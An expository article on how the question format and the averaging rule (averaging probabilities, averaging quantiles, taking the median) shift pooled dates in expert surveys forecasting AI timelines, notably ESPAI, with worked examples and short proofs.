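# Asking for probabilities by year or years by probability, and how the choice interacts with averaging forecasts

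## Two ways to ask for a date and two ways to average the answers

In October 2023, a survey asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who got the question were randomly assigned one of two versions. About half named the years by which this would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and their pooled answers put the 50% point 17 years away. The rest gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their pooled answers put the 50% point 34 years away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures, as well as an estimate from all the answers combined of a 50% chance by 2047.

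Anyone who surveys people about when something will happen has to make two choices. The first is whether to supply years and ask for probabilities, or supply probabilities and ask for years. The second is whether to combine the answers by averaging people's probabilities or by averaging their years. Each choice can change the resulting date by a lot, even if nobody's opinion about the future has changed.

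The figures of 17 and 34 years come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs with academic colleagues. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, counts four rounds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods: 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round drew 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. ESPAI calls the event in the question high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Some respondents were instead asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which, for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The two events sound similar, but the 2023 forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and only in 2116 for FAOL. That gap is a separate puzzle, since it involves two descriptions of the event. The gap between 17 and 34 years is in a way stranger, because the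 event and its description stay the same.

### One person's curve, read in two directions

A graph can show when one researcher, Ada, thinks an event will happen. The horizontal axis shows future years, and the vertical axis shows the probability, from 0 to 100%, that she gives to the event having happened by each year. The resulting line is her cumulative curve (statisticians say cumulative distribution function, or CDF). It starts near zero and climbs. It may go flat for a while but must never fall, since anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. Real respondents sometimes break this rule. In 2023, the ESPAI team threw out 555 answers from 206 participants because the probabilities went down as the years went on.

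Write $F(t)$ for the height of the curve at $t$ years from now. Suppose Ada's beliefs are these:

| Years from now | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's probability that it has happened | 10% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

So $F(20) = 30\%$ and $F(50) = 75\%$. In the other direction, $Q(p)$ is the year at which the curve reaches probability $p$, so $Q(50\%) = 30$ and $Q(90\%) = 90$. These years are quantiles of her forecast. The 50% quantile is the median, and she thinks the event is as likely to happen before that year as after it. $Q$ is the inverse of $F$, so if $F(t) = p$ and the curve is rising at $t$, then $Q(p) = t$.

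In the fixed-years format, Ada receives years and answers with probabilities. She finds each year on the bottom axis and reads the height of the curve above it. For 10, 20 and 50 years, ESPAI's usual choices, she answers 10%, 30% and 75%. (For HLMI, ESPAI uses 40 years instead of 50 because of a slip in an earlier round, which the team kept so that rounds would stay comparable.) In the fixed-probabilities format, she receives probabilities and answers with years. She finds each probability on the side axis, goes across to the curve and reads the year below. For 10%, 50% and 90%, she answers 10, 30 and 90 years.

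*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) plots all the raw answers to one such question from the 2023 data on the same axes. The fixed-years answers fall on three vertical lines, one above each year in the question, and the fixed-probabilities answers fall on three horizontal lines.

If Ada is consistent, all her answers sit on one rising curve, and her answers in one format limit what she can say in the other. If she names 30 years for 50%, she must give no more than 50% for 20 years and no less than 50% for 50 years. These limits are fairly loose, because three points don't determine a curve. Her fixed-probabilities answers would also fit a curve that stood at 15% in year 20, or at 45%. ESPAI never gives both formats to the same person, so it can't show whether an individual's answers contradict each other across formats, but it can compare groups. Respondents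 were assigned to a format at random, so the two halves should hold much the same range of beliefs. With many hundreds of people in each half, the 50% dates should be close together if people answer both formats from the same curve.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the first ESPAI round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote that, for an ideal reasoner, the two formats sample different points on one cumulative curve and are otherwise "logically equivalent". Yet their respondents' answers differed between the formats on every question about dates, and in the pilot studies too. Other recent surveys about HLMI had asked for years at fixed probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting tended to ask for probabilities at fixed years. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which format gives more accurate forecasts, so they used both and averaged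 over them.

A survey curve can be read in both directions, just as Ada's can. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) print one of theirs as two tables in *Forecasting AI Progress*. For a cross-section of machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019, the table organized by probability shows human-level machine intelligence reaching 50% in 2060, and the table organized by year shows 49.7% for 2060. The difference is small, as one would expect from rounding to whole years. The tables agree just as closely at lower probabilities, with 10% reached in 2034 and a probability of 10.8% for 2035.

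Even for a perfectly consistent person, the two readings differ in one case, when the person thinks the event might never happen. Suppose Ben gives that a 20% chance. His curve levels off at 80%, so $Q(90\%)$ does not exist. In the fixed-years format he can still answer, with 80% or less for any year. In the fixed-probabilities format he has to write "never" or "infinity", as some ESPAI respondents did, and the analysts then have to substitute a number, which in 2023 was 100,000,000 years.

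### From many curves to one

Pooling requires a full curve from each respondent, but each gives only three points, so the ESPAI team first fits a gamma distribution to them. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but generally not three, and the fitted curve differs a little from the person's answers. This seems not to matter much, because when Adamczewski refitted the 2023 answers with curves that pass through all three points, the pooled result barely changed.

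The choice of what to average matters more. Suppose Ada has two colleagues. Cleo expects the event soon, and Dev expects it late.

| | Probability by year 25 | Year of 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 95% | 10 |
| Ada | 40% | 30 |
| Dev | 15% | 80 |
| Mean | 50% | 40 |
| Middle value | 40% | 30 |

Averaging probabilities means picking a year, taking everyone's probability for that year, and computing the mean. Doing this for every year gives the pooled curve. With $k$ people it is

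$$F_{\text{pooled}}(t) = \frac{F_1(t) + F_2(t) + \dots + F_k(t)}{k}.$$

Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call this vertical averaging because it runs up and down on the graph. An older name is the linear pool. The three colleagues' pooled curve reaches 50% at year 25. ESPAI has used vertical averaging in its published analyses.

Averaging quantiles means picking a probability, taking the year at which each person's curve reaches it, and computing the mean of those years:

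$$Q_{\text{pooled}}(p) = \frac{Q_1(p) + Q_2(p) + \dots + Q_k(p)}{k}.$$

This method averages the years at each probability, and Taylor and Meng call it horizontal averaging. For the same three people with the same beliefs, the 50% date is now year 40. The method only works if everyone's curve keeps rising, because on a flat stretch many years have the same probability and there is no way to choose among them.

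Median pooling uses the middle person's value instead of the mean. At year 25 the middle probability is 40%, and at 50% probability the middle year is 30, so the three colleagues' date becomes year 30. Hora and colleagues (2013) showed in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* that, under certain conditions, taking the middle probability at each year gives the same curve as taking the middle year at each probability. Adamczewski cites this convenience as the reason for preferring the median. The middle person can change along the curve, but with these three it is always Ada.

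People who combine forecasts of Covid deaths, electricity prices or inflation also have to choose between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) compared the two methods in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* and found that averaging quantiles always gives the narrower forecast. In many of those fields the forecasts come from models, which can produce the same complete curve whichever axis the question starts from. When the forecasts come from a survey of people, the choice of question can also change the answers.

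The headline date is the year at which the pooled curve reaches 50%, which for HLMI in the 2023 survey is 2047. A single year is a poor summary of a curve. The same forecast gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, and Adamczewski reads its 80% point as 2110. Adamczewski therefore advises against reducing the results to the 50% year if possible, and suggests giving the years of 20% and 80% probability instead.

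### The format effect and the pooling effect

A headline date can depend on both how the question is asked and how the answers are averaged. These are easy to confuse because both involve a choice between years and probabilities.

There is a format effect if respondents who get the fixed-years format describe later or earlier curves than they would have described in the fixed-probabilities format. The effect arises when people answer, before anyone analyzes the numbers. To measure it, a survey has to assign the formats at random and then treat both sets of answers in the same way, as ESPAI did to get its 17 and 34 years.

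The pooling effect comes from how analysts combine answers they already have. Cleo, Ada and Dev produced headline dates of 25, 30 and 40 years from the same set of beliefs, so the spread is entirely a pooling effect. Analysts can measure it by averaging the individual answers a second way, without running an experiment. A group who all had the same curve would show no pooling effect but could still show a large format effect. If people disagreed with each other but each answered consistently in both formats, there would be no format effect, but there could be a large pooling effect.

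Any published date from a survey of this kind depends on both the question format and the rule for averaging answers. The 2047 figure combines answers from two formats in nearly equal parts by averaging probabilities. A different mix of formats would have changed it, and a different rule might have too. Another rule could also have changed the 17, the 34 and the gap between them, since each number is the 50% point of an average over several hundred people. Adamczewski rates the switch from the mean of probabilities to the median as having a high impact on the pooled curve, but he rates his confidence that the switch is an improvement as "very low".

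This makes it hard to compare surveys. Suppose one team asks for years and publishes the median answer, another asks for probabilities and publishes the year when the mean probability reaches 50%, and the two dates are 15 years apart. From the dates alone, nobody can tell whether the two groups of experts disagree or whether they hold the same views and the question format, the averaging rule or both produced the gap. ESPAI is more useful here than most surveys because it randomised the format and released the anonymised answers, so other researchers can compare formats under the same rule or apply different rules to the same answers.

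## What the mathematics says about averaging probabilities and averaging years

Suppose everyone in a survey gives consistent answers across the two formats, so any difference between two pooled dates comes from the averaging rule. Let $F_V$ be the pooled curve from averaging probabilities (vertical averaging) and $Q_H$ be the pooled years from averaging years (horizontal averaging). As before, $F_i$ is person $i$'s curve and $Q_i$ is its inverse.

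Drawing a random year from the averaged probabilities is equivalent to picking one person at random and drawing a year from that person's curve. Drawing from the averaged years is equivalent to picking a probability at random, say 37%, finding the year at which each person's curve reaches 37%, and taking the mean of those years. Each draw therefore comes from one person's curve in the first case and combines everyone's curves in the second.

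### The same mean and a smaller variance

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler proved in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that the two pooled forecasts have the same mean and that averaging quantiles gives the lower variance. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.) Both results hold whatever the shape of the individual curves, and both have short proofs.

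The mean of a forecast is the average waiting time, which on the graph is the area above the curve and below the 100% line, starting from today. We can divide this area into thin vertical strips, one for each year. The height of each strip is the probability that the event still hasn't happened, and averaging probabilities averages these heights. We can also divide the area into thin horizontal strips, one for each probability. The length of each strip is the number of years until the curve reaches that probability, and averaging years averages these lengths. With either method, the pooled area is the average of the individual areas, so the pooled mean is the average of the individual means.

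For the variance, take two people, Eve and Finn, and compare the average squared year in the two forecasts. A draw from averaged probabilities is Eve's year half the time and Finn's year the other half, so each probability $p$ contributes the average of the squares, $\frac{1}{2}(Q_E(p)^2 + Q_F(p)^2)$. A draw from averaged years is the midpoint, so each $p$ contributes the square of the average, $\left(\frac{Q_E(p)+Q_F(p)}{2}\right)^2$. The average of two squares exceeds the square of the average by $\left(\frac{Q_E(p)-Q_F(p)}{2}\right)^2$, which can't be negative. Since the means are equal, the variances differ by the same amount as the average squares:

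$$\text{Var}_V - \text{Var}_H = \frac{1}{4}\int_0^1 \left(Q_E(p) - Q_F(p)\right)^2 dp.$$

The gap in variance is a quarter of the average squared horizontal distance between the two curves. It is zero only if Eve and Finn give identical forecasts, and it grows quickly as their forecasts move apart. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) points out in a summary of the theory that the inequality also holds for fourth powers and every higher even power.

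The difference is easiest to see with two curves that differ only in their centres. Suppose Eve's forecast is a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred 20 years from now, and Finn's is centred 60 years from now, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. At every probability, Finn's year is 40 years after Eve's, so the average of the two is 20 years after Eve's. Averaging years therefore produces a bell curve centred 40 years from now, still with a standard deviation of 5 years.

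Averaging probabilities instead gives a pooled curve that climbs to 50% around year 20, as Eve's probability goes from 0 to 100%, stays near 50%, then climbs to 100% around year 60. The pooled distribution has a standard deviation of about 21 years.

| | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 15.8 | 40 | 64.2 |
| Averaging years | 33.6 | 40 | 46.4 |

The averaged-years forecast puts 80% of its probability between years 33.6 and 46.4. Eve and Finn each give that period a probability of about 0.3%. The dispute about sharpness, discussed below, is over whether this is a sensible compromise or an absurd one.

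Both rules give a headline date of year 40 here, but a small change can move the averaged-probabilities date by many years, because the pooled curve stays within half a percentage point of 50% from year 32 to year 48. If Eve's forecast gets 51% of the weight and Finn's gets 49%, averaging probabilities gives a date of about year 30, while averaging years gives 39.6.

Averaging years kept the bell shape because the two curves belong to a location-scale family, a set of curves that differ only by sliding and stretching. Each person's year at probability $p$ can be written as $Q_i(p) = \theta_i + \sigma_i L(p)$, where $\theta_i$ is the slide, $\sigma_i$ is the stretch and $L$ is the shape they share. Averaging these years gives a curve of the same form, with the average slide and the average stretch. Fakoor and colleagues trace this result to Thomas and Ross (1980). They also cite a proof by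 Genest (1992) that averaging is the only rule that keeps the pooled curve in the family, among rules that calculate the pooled year at each probability from the individual years at that probability.

Fakoor and colleagues note that keeping a distribution's shape is desirable if the shape is right, and a problem if it was only a working assumption. ESPAI's gamma curves are a working assumption, since analysts fitted them to respondents' answers and the respondents never saw them.

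### Two forecasters with medians of 10 and 40 years

People's forecasts of waiting times are usually right-skewed, with a long tail of late dates, because an event can't happen before today but can always take longer than expected. The simplest example is an exponential waiting time, where the chance of the event happening in the next year, if it hasn't happened yet, never changes.

Suppose Eve now has an exponential forecast with a median of 10 years. She gives the event a 50% chance in the first ten years, a 50% chance in the next ten if it hasn't happened by then, and so on. Finn's forecast works the same way with a median of 40 years. Their curves are

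$$F_E(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/10} \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_F(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/40}.$$

Averaging years is easy. Turning the curves around gives $Q_E(p) = 10\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$ and $Q_F(p) = 40\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$, so the mean is

$$Q_H(p) = 25\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

The pooled forecast is exponential with a median of 25 years. It reaches probability p after 25 × log₂(1/(1 − p)) years, which is 25 × 0.152 = 3.8 years at 10% and 25 × 3.32 = 83 years at 90%.

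Averaging probabilities gives

$$F_V(t) = 1 - \frac{2^{-t/10} + 2^{-t/40}}{2},$$

which is no longer exponential. To find when this curve reaches probability $p$, substitute $x = 2^{-t/40}$. Then $2^{-t/10} = x^4$, and the equation becomes $x^4 + x = 2(1-p)$. For the median this is $x^4 + x = 1$, with the solution $x \approx 0.7245$, and turning $x$ back into years gives $t \approx 18.6$. As a check, Eve's probability by year 18.6 is 72.5% and Finn's is 27.5%, which average to 50%.

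| | Eve | Finn | Averaging probabilities | Averaging years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% year | 1.5 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 25% year | 4.2 | 16.6 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| 50% year | 10 | 40 | 18.6 | 25 |
| 75% year | 20 | 80 | 45.2 | 50 |
| 90% year | 33.2 | 132.9 | 93.3 | 83.0 |
| Mean | 14.4 | 57.7 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| Standard deviation | 14.4 | 57.7 | 47.3 | 36.1 |

Consistent with the theorems, both pooled distributions have a mean of 36.1 years, and averaging years gives the lower standard deviation. But the headline dates are more than six years apart, because they are medians, and distributions with the same mean can have different medians.

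The two pooled curves have the same mean but different medians. They cross at about year 63, when both are near 83%. Before then, the averaged-probabilities curve is higher, with a maximum gap of nearly 10 percentage points. Afterward it is lower by less than 3 points, but for a very long time. The areas between the curves before and after the crossing are exactly equal, so the differences cancel in the mean. The median depends only on where each curve reaches 50%, which happens well before the crossing, so the later differences can't offset the earlier ones.

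The steepness of the curves determines which method gives the earlier median. At year 25, halfway between the two medians, Eve's probability is 82%, which is 32 points above 50%, and Finn's is 35%, which is 15 points below. Eve's is further from 50% because her curve is steeper. The two probabilities average 59%, so the averaged-probabilities curve must have passed 50% some years earlier.

Right skew alone doesn't guarantee that averaging probabilities gives the earlier date. Suppose instead that Finn is sure nothing will happen for 30 years and after that has the same exponential forecast as Eve. The medians are still 10 and 40, both forecasts are still right-skewed, and averaging years still gives 25. But averaging probabilities now gives a later date, 31.7, because Finn's probability is still zero at year 25 and the average is only 41%. In the original example, averaging probabilities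 gave the earlier date because the person who expected a later date was also much more uncertain about it. This is a natural pattern for waiting times, because a forecast with a median of two years has much less room to spread out on the early side than one with a median of 60. But the pattern depends on what people believe, so a survey has to check for it.

The table also shows that a forecast with lower variance can still be wider over some intervals. The averaged-years forecast has the lower variance, but its middle half runs from 10.4 to 50 years, a width of 39.6, compared with 7.0 to 45.2, a width of 38.2, for averaged probabilities. The theorem that averaging years narrows every interval around the median needs extra conditions. In Taylor and Meng's version, the individual forecasts must all have the same symmetric, single-peaked shape and the same width, with their means placed symmetrically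 around the overall mean.

Most of the variance gap comes from the far tail. Finn gives a 3.1% chance that the event is more than 200 years away, and Eve gives almost none. Averaging their probabilities gives about 1.6%, half of Finn's figure, while averaging their years gives 0.4%. Fakoor and colleagues prove more generally that, for two forecasters and under mild conditions, averaging probabilities produces a scaled-down version of the fatter tail, while averaging quantiles produces a tail that shrinks faster.

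### What one extreme answer can do

The equal-mean theorem assumes that every forecast has a finite mean, which is not a safe assumption in a survey about distant technology. If any respondent gives the event even a 1% chance of never happening, their expected waiting time is infinite. Both pooled means are then infinite too, so their equality is uninformative.

Such people affect the pooled curves very differently. One person in a group of 1,000 can move the averaged-probabilities curve by at most a tenth of a percentage point at any year, even by changing every answer. The averaged-years curve has no such limit. If that person writes "never" for the 50% year and the analysts replace it with 100,000,000 years, as they did in the 2023 ESPAI, that one answer adds 100,000 years to the pooled median.

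Something close to this happens with the real answers. In the raw responses that Adamczewski lists for the 2023 question about full automation of labor, the mean number of years given for 50% probability is about 784,000, while the median is 70. Adamczewski concludes that any arithmetic mean of years would be "dominated by extremely large values", and gives up on it. Taking the geometric mean (multiplying the $k$ years together and taking the $k$th root) would reduce the problem, but he reports numerical and conceptual difficulties with that too. The median was the only method he could apply to years.

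So for surveys like ESPAI, the comparison of 18.6 and 25 years illustrates the mechanism, but a plain average of years is reasonable only if the analysts first decide how to handle the extreme answers. The theorems matter more for smaller panels and for questions where nobody gives an answer in the millions of years.

### The median gives one curve in both directions

Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities or over years. In a footnote he called it "probably a theorem" that the two curves always match, and invited readers to send a proof or a counterexample. They do always match for an odd number of people, and the proof takes only a few lines.

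Pick any year $t$ and any probability $p$. A person's curve has reached $p$ by year $t$ exactly when that person's year for $p$ is $t$ or earlier:

$$F_i(t) \ge p \iff Q_i(p) \le t.$$

Now suppose there are $2m+1$ people. The middle probability at year $t$ is at least $p$ exactly when $m+1$ or more people have $F_i(t) \ge p$. The middle year for $p$ is $t$ or earlier exactly when $m+1$ or more people have $Q_i(p) \le t$. But anyone who meets one of these conditions also meets the other, so the two counts are always equal, and

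$$\text{median of the } F_i(t) \ge p \iff \text{median of the } Q_i(p) \le t.$$

The median years are the quantiles of the curve formed by the median probabilities, because each function is the inverse of the other. Both sets of medians therefore describe the same curve.

The proof also covers curves with flat stretches, as long as $Q_i(p)$ means the earliest year at which the curve reaches $p$. Someone whose curve never reaches $p$ counts as having a later year than everyone else, so there is no need to invent a number of years for them.

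Hora and his co-authors proved the equivalence in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, eleven years before Adamczewski asked about it. Taylor and Meng state it explicitly for an odd number of forecasts.

With an even number of people, the two directions can give different medians. The median is then usually the mean of the two middle values, which brings back the question of whether to average probabilities or years. Eve and Finn's answers are the only two values, so their median date is 18.6 years in one direction and 25 in the other. In a survey of several hundred people, the two middle answers are normally so close together that this hardly matters.

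The median also has drawbacks. It loses the equal-mean property, as Taylor and Meng note, and it ignores how far the answers on either side are from it. With Cleo, Ada and Dev, whose median years were 10, 30 and 80, the pooled date stays at 30 years if Dev changes his answer from 80 to 8,000, or if Cleo changes hers from 10 to 29. This stability is useful when some answers look like jokes or typing errors, but it also leaves out real information about what the group believes, such as Cleo's change of mind.

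Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, describe the median as the most extreme form of trimming, which discards all but the central value at each point. Taking the median usually produces a narrower pooled forecast than averaging probabilities. In every ESPAI question that Adamczewski plots, the median curve starts below the averaged-probabilities curve and ends above it, because a few people with high probabilities pull the average up early on and a few with low probabilities pull it down later, without moving the median.

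### Whether a narrower forecast is a better one

Averaging years gives a forecast with less variance than averaging probabilities, and forecasting researchers disagree about whether this is good. A forecaster is calibrated if, over many questions, events happen before her 10% year 10% of the time, before her median year half the time, and so on. A forecast is sharp if it is narrow. The researchers all agree that sharpness is worth having only if it doesn't ruin calibration, so they disagree about whether pooled forecasts tend to be too wide or too narrow.

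Lichtendahl and colleagues worried that averaging probabilities produces forecasts that are too wide. If every individual forecast is calibrated, the average of their probabilities will not be, unless all the forecasts are identical. For example, Eve and Finn each roll a die, look only at their own, and forecast the total. If Eve rolled a 2, she gives equal chances to every total from 3 to 8. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and each has a variance of 2.9. The midpoint of their best guesses has an average squared error of only 1.5, because it uses both dice. A pooled forecast centred there should therefore have a variance of about 1.5. Averaging quantiles gives a variance of 2.9, twice what it should be, and averaging probabilities gives 4.4 on average, three times what it should be.

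Lichtendahl and colleagues add that averaging quantiles may do better even when the averaged probabilities are already overconfident, because the pooled forecast's shape matters as well as its width.

The opposing case comes from Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has spent decades collecting and scoring the judgments of experts. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, breaks the difference between the two rules into two steps:

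$$\text{Var}_V = \text{average variance} + \text{variance of the means} \;\ge\; \text{average variance} \;\ge\; \text{Var}_H.$$

The variance of averaged probabilities has one part for people's individual uncertainty and another for how much their best guesses disagree. Averaging quantiles removes the disagreement part. It can also reduce the variance below the average of the individual variances if some people are more uncertain than others or their curves have different shapes. In the exponential example, the variance is about 2,238 for averaged probabilities and 1,301 for averaged quantiles, while the average of the individual variances is about 1,769.

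So under averaged quantiles, the stated uncertainty does not depend on how far apart the experts are. If Finn's bell curve moves from year 60 to year 600, the averaged-years forecast is centred on year 310, and its standard deviation is still 5 years. The two experts now disagree by nearly six centuries, yet their joint forecast is almost certain to within a decade or so. Cooke's simple summary is that the pooled median is the average of the experts' medians, and the width of the pooled interval is the average of the widths of their intervals.

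At each probability, the slope of the pooled curve is the harmonic mean of the individual slopes, which is closer to the smallest of them than an ordinary average would be. Cooke gives the example of 0.01 and 0.99, which have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of about 0.02. At the early and late ends of the forecast, at least one expert's curve is usually almost flat, so the pooled curve is almost flat there too and most of the probability ends up in the middle.

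Whether this is overconfidence depends on the experts. Suppose Eve and Finn each state a standard deviation of 1 year, but their errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 3 years. The midpoint of their guesses has an average squared error of 4.5. Averaging quantiles gives a variance of 1, which is far too confident. Averaging probabilities gives a variance of 5.5 on average, which is slightly too cautious but much closer. When people are overconfident, their disagreement is a useful sign that their own intervals are too narrow, and only averaging probabilities widens the combined forecast to reflect it.

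Cooke thinks experts are mostly like this. Across 49 studies, only 140 of the 530 experts passed a standard test of statistical accuracy. Averaged quantiles failed the test in 28 of the studies, while averaged probabilities failed it in two. Results from other fields are more mixed.

He does think averaging quantiles is appropriate for interpolation. Suppose experts have described their uncertainty about how widely a plume of pollution will have spread 10 km and 20 km downwind, and a forecast is needed for 15 km. The uncertainty at 15 km should fall between the other two, but averaging probabilities can give a forecast with more variance than the one for 20 km. Averaging quantiles avoids this. However, the two forecasts being averaged here describe different quantities, rather than a disagreement about the same one.

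Howerton and colleagues, who work on combining epidemic models, argue that the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles should depend on what the disagreement between forecasts represents. If each forecast describes a future that might really happen, the pooled forecast should keep the disagreement, so they average probabilities. If the forecasts are all noisy estimates of one correct distribution, the disagreement is like sampling error, and averaging quantiles cancels it out. They recommend choosing on this basis when there are no past results to learn from, as is usually the case for a survey about a one-time event.

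For AI timelines, the first description seems closer to the truth, at least for some questions. Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities of full automation of labor by 2080 and by 2100 form two large clusters, near 0% and near 100%. Their answers don't look like noisy versions of a single view. A forecast that put most of its probability between the two groups would represent a view few of them hold.

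Cooke's objection has less force for waiting times than for bell curves. When people who expect later dates are also more uncertain, averaging their years widens the pooled forecast as their dates move later. If the median of Finn's exponential forecast rises from 40 years to 400, the standard deviation of the averaged-years forecast rises from 36 years to 296. Averaging years does worst when people's forecasts are far apart and each person is very confident.

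### Rules between the two

Taylor and Meng propose angular combining, which allows compromises between averaging years and averaging probabilities. A straight line sloping down to the right across the graph crosses each forecaster's curve exactly once, because the curves rise. The mean of the crossing points, in both year and probability, is one point on the pooled curve. Sliding the line across the graph at a constant angle traces out the rest. The method averages years when the line is horizontal (0 degrees) and probabilities when it is vertical (90 degrees).

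Taylor and Meng prove that the pooled mean is the same at every angle, and that every angle below 90 degrees gives a lower variance than averaging probabilities. Their proof that the variance rises steadily with the angle covers only forecasts with the same symmetric, single-peaked shape and the same width, so the variance may not rise steadily for skewed waiting times. For an odd number of people, taking the median along a line at any angle gives the same curve.

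Taylor and Meng found that for two well-separated bell curves, the pooled forecast has one peak until the angle passes about 85 degrees, when the peak splits in two. Unlike horizontal lines, slanted lines also work where someone's curve is flat.

Yu, Taylor and Meng later proposed, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, letting the slope change along the curve. A single combined forecast can then, for example, average probabilities in the middle and years in the tails. Some choices of slope make the result even narrower than averaging years everywhere, and others make it wider than averaging probabilities everywhere.

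Both methods have settings that their inventors intend people to choose using past forecasts and outcomes. Weekly forecasts of Covid deaths provide plenty of this data, but a survey about the arrival of HLMI provides none, so its analysts would have to choose the angle by judgment. They would also have to choose the graph's scale, because a 45-degree angle gives a different rule when the axis covers 100 years than when it covers 1,000.

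## Why each question format leads to one averaging rule

The fixed-years format makes it easy to average probabilities. If everyone in a survey gives a probability for 20 years from now, analysts can average those answers without knowing what anyone thinks about other years. The fixed-probabilities format makes it just as easy to average years, since everyone names a year for the same probability, such as 50%.

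Averaging the quantity people weren't asked for is harder. Suppose people gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years, and the analysts want to average the years at which their probabilities reach 50%. Few people will have answered exactly 50% for one of those years, so the analysts have to draw a curve through or near each person's three answers and read the year off it. If people named years instead, the analysts need the same kind of curve to average probabilities, because each person named different years.

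| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-years answers | Use the answers as given | Needs a curve for each person |
| Fixed-probabilities answers | Needs a curve for each person | Use the answers as given |
| Both formats in one estimate | Needs a curve for each person | Needs a curve for each person |

The easy pairings work surprisingly well on ESPAI's question about HLMI, even without fitted curves. In the raw 2023 answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the mean probability is 18.3% for 10 years, 34.7% for 20 years and 54.6% for 40 years. A straight line between the last two points crosses 50% at about 35 years, close to the published figure of 34 for the fixed-years respondents, which relies on a curve fitted to each person's answers. Among fixed-probabilities respondents, a few enormous answers raise the mean answer for 50% to 1,310 years from now, which is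 useless, but the median is 20 years and needs no curve either.

ESPAI's team fits curves anyway, mainly because it wants one estimate from both formats. It can't average one person's probability for year 20 with another person's year for 50% until it has fitted a full curve to each person's answers. Adamczewski gives two further reasons. "Ten years from now" meant 2032 in the 2022 survey and 2033 in the 2023 survey, so even fixed-years answers refer to different calendar years in different rounds. And combining the HLMI and FAOL answers, as he prefers to do, means matching a question that goes up to 40 years with one that goes up to 50.

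### From three answers to a gamma curve

Grace and colleagues introduced the method for the 2016 survey, and the later rounds kept it. The first step is to write each person's answers as three pairs, each with a number of years and a probability. Ada named 10, 30 and 90 years for 10%, 50% and 90%, so her pairs are (10, 10%), (30, 50%) and (90, 90%). The rest of the calculation is the same whether the survey gave the probabilities and asked for years or gave the years and asked for probabilities.

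The analysts then look for a gamma curve close to the three points. Under a gamma distribution, the probability density at $t$ years from now is proportional to

$$t^{\,k-1}e^{-t/\theta}.$$

The number $\theta$ stretches the curve along the time axis, and $k$ sets its shape. With $k = 1$, the curve is the one for the exponential waiting time that Eve and Finn had, which climbs fastest at the start. With a larger $k$, the curve stays low for a while and then rises in an S shape. Every gamma curve starts at zero today and approaches 100% over time.

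The best curve is the one that minimises the squared error in probability,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(p_i - F(t_i)\right)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the person's probability for year $t_i$ and $F(t_i)$ is the height of the gamma curve there. For Ada, the closest gamma curve gives roughly 13%, 47% and 93% at the three years where she said 10%, 50% and 90%. Its median is about 32 years instead of her 30.

Finally, the analysts average the heights of everyone's curves at each year, giving the two formats equal weight, and find the year when the average reaches 50%.

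This procedure needs all three pairs, so in 2023 Grace and colleagues excluded 568 incomplete answers, although a point-by-point average could use an answer with two of the three boxes filled in. Answers of "never" are less of a problem. In 2022 the team replaced "never" with the largest number any other respondent had given, and it reports that the 2023 results were insensitive to the size of the substitute. That makes sense when averaging probabilities, because beyond a certain point, moving someone's date later can't lower their probability for 2047 any further.

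### Where the fitted curves go wrong

Ada's curve misses each of her answers by about three percentage points, which is harmless. Some people's answers are much further from any gamma curve. Suppose Hugo thinks HLMI is fairly close unless the field has missed something fundamental, in which case it could take a very long time. He gives 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 150 years for 90%.

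A gamma curve can pass exactly through Hugo's first two points, but it then reaches 90% in about year 18 and is practically at 100% by year 150. It misses his third answer by 132 years but by only 10 percentage points, because a probability can't exceed 100%. The squared error in probability is 0.01, and no other gamma curve does noticeably better. So the procedure fits the two early answers and in effect ignores the late one, where Hugo recorded his main doubt.

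An error can be at most 10 percentage points upward at the 90% point or downward at the 10% point, but it can be up to 50 points in either direction at the 50% point. Least squares therefore tends to fit the middle more closely at the expense of the ends. This is a strange way to treat answers in the fixed-probabilities format. Hugo was given the probabilities and chose the years, so any imprecision is in his years, but the formula measures the error in probability.

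Adamczewski found cases like this in the real 2023 data. One respondent put 90% at 150 years, where the fitted gamma curve gives 99.98%. He measures the gap in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the fit multiplied this respondent's odds by 777. When a fit to fixed-probabilities answers went badly wrong, the large errors were always at the 10% or 90% answer, never at the 50% answer.

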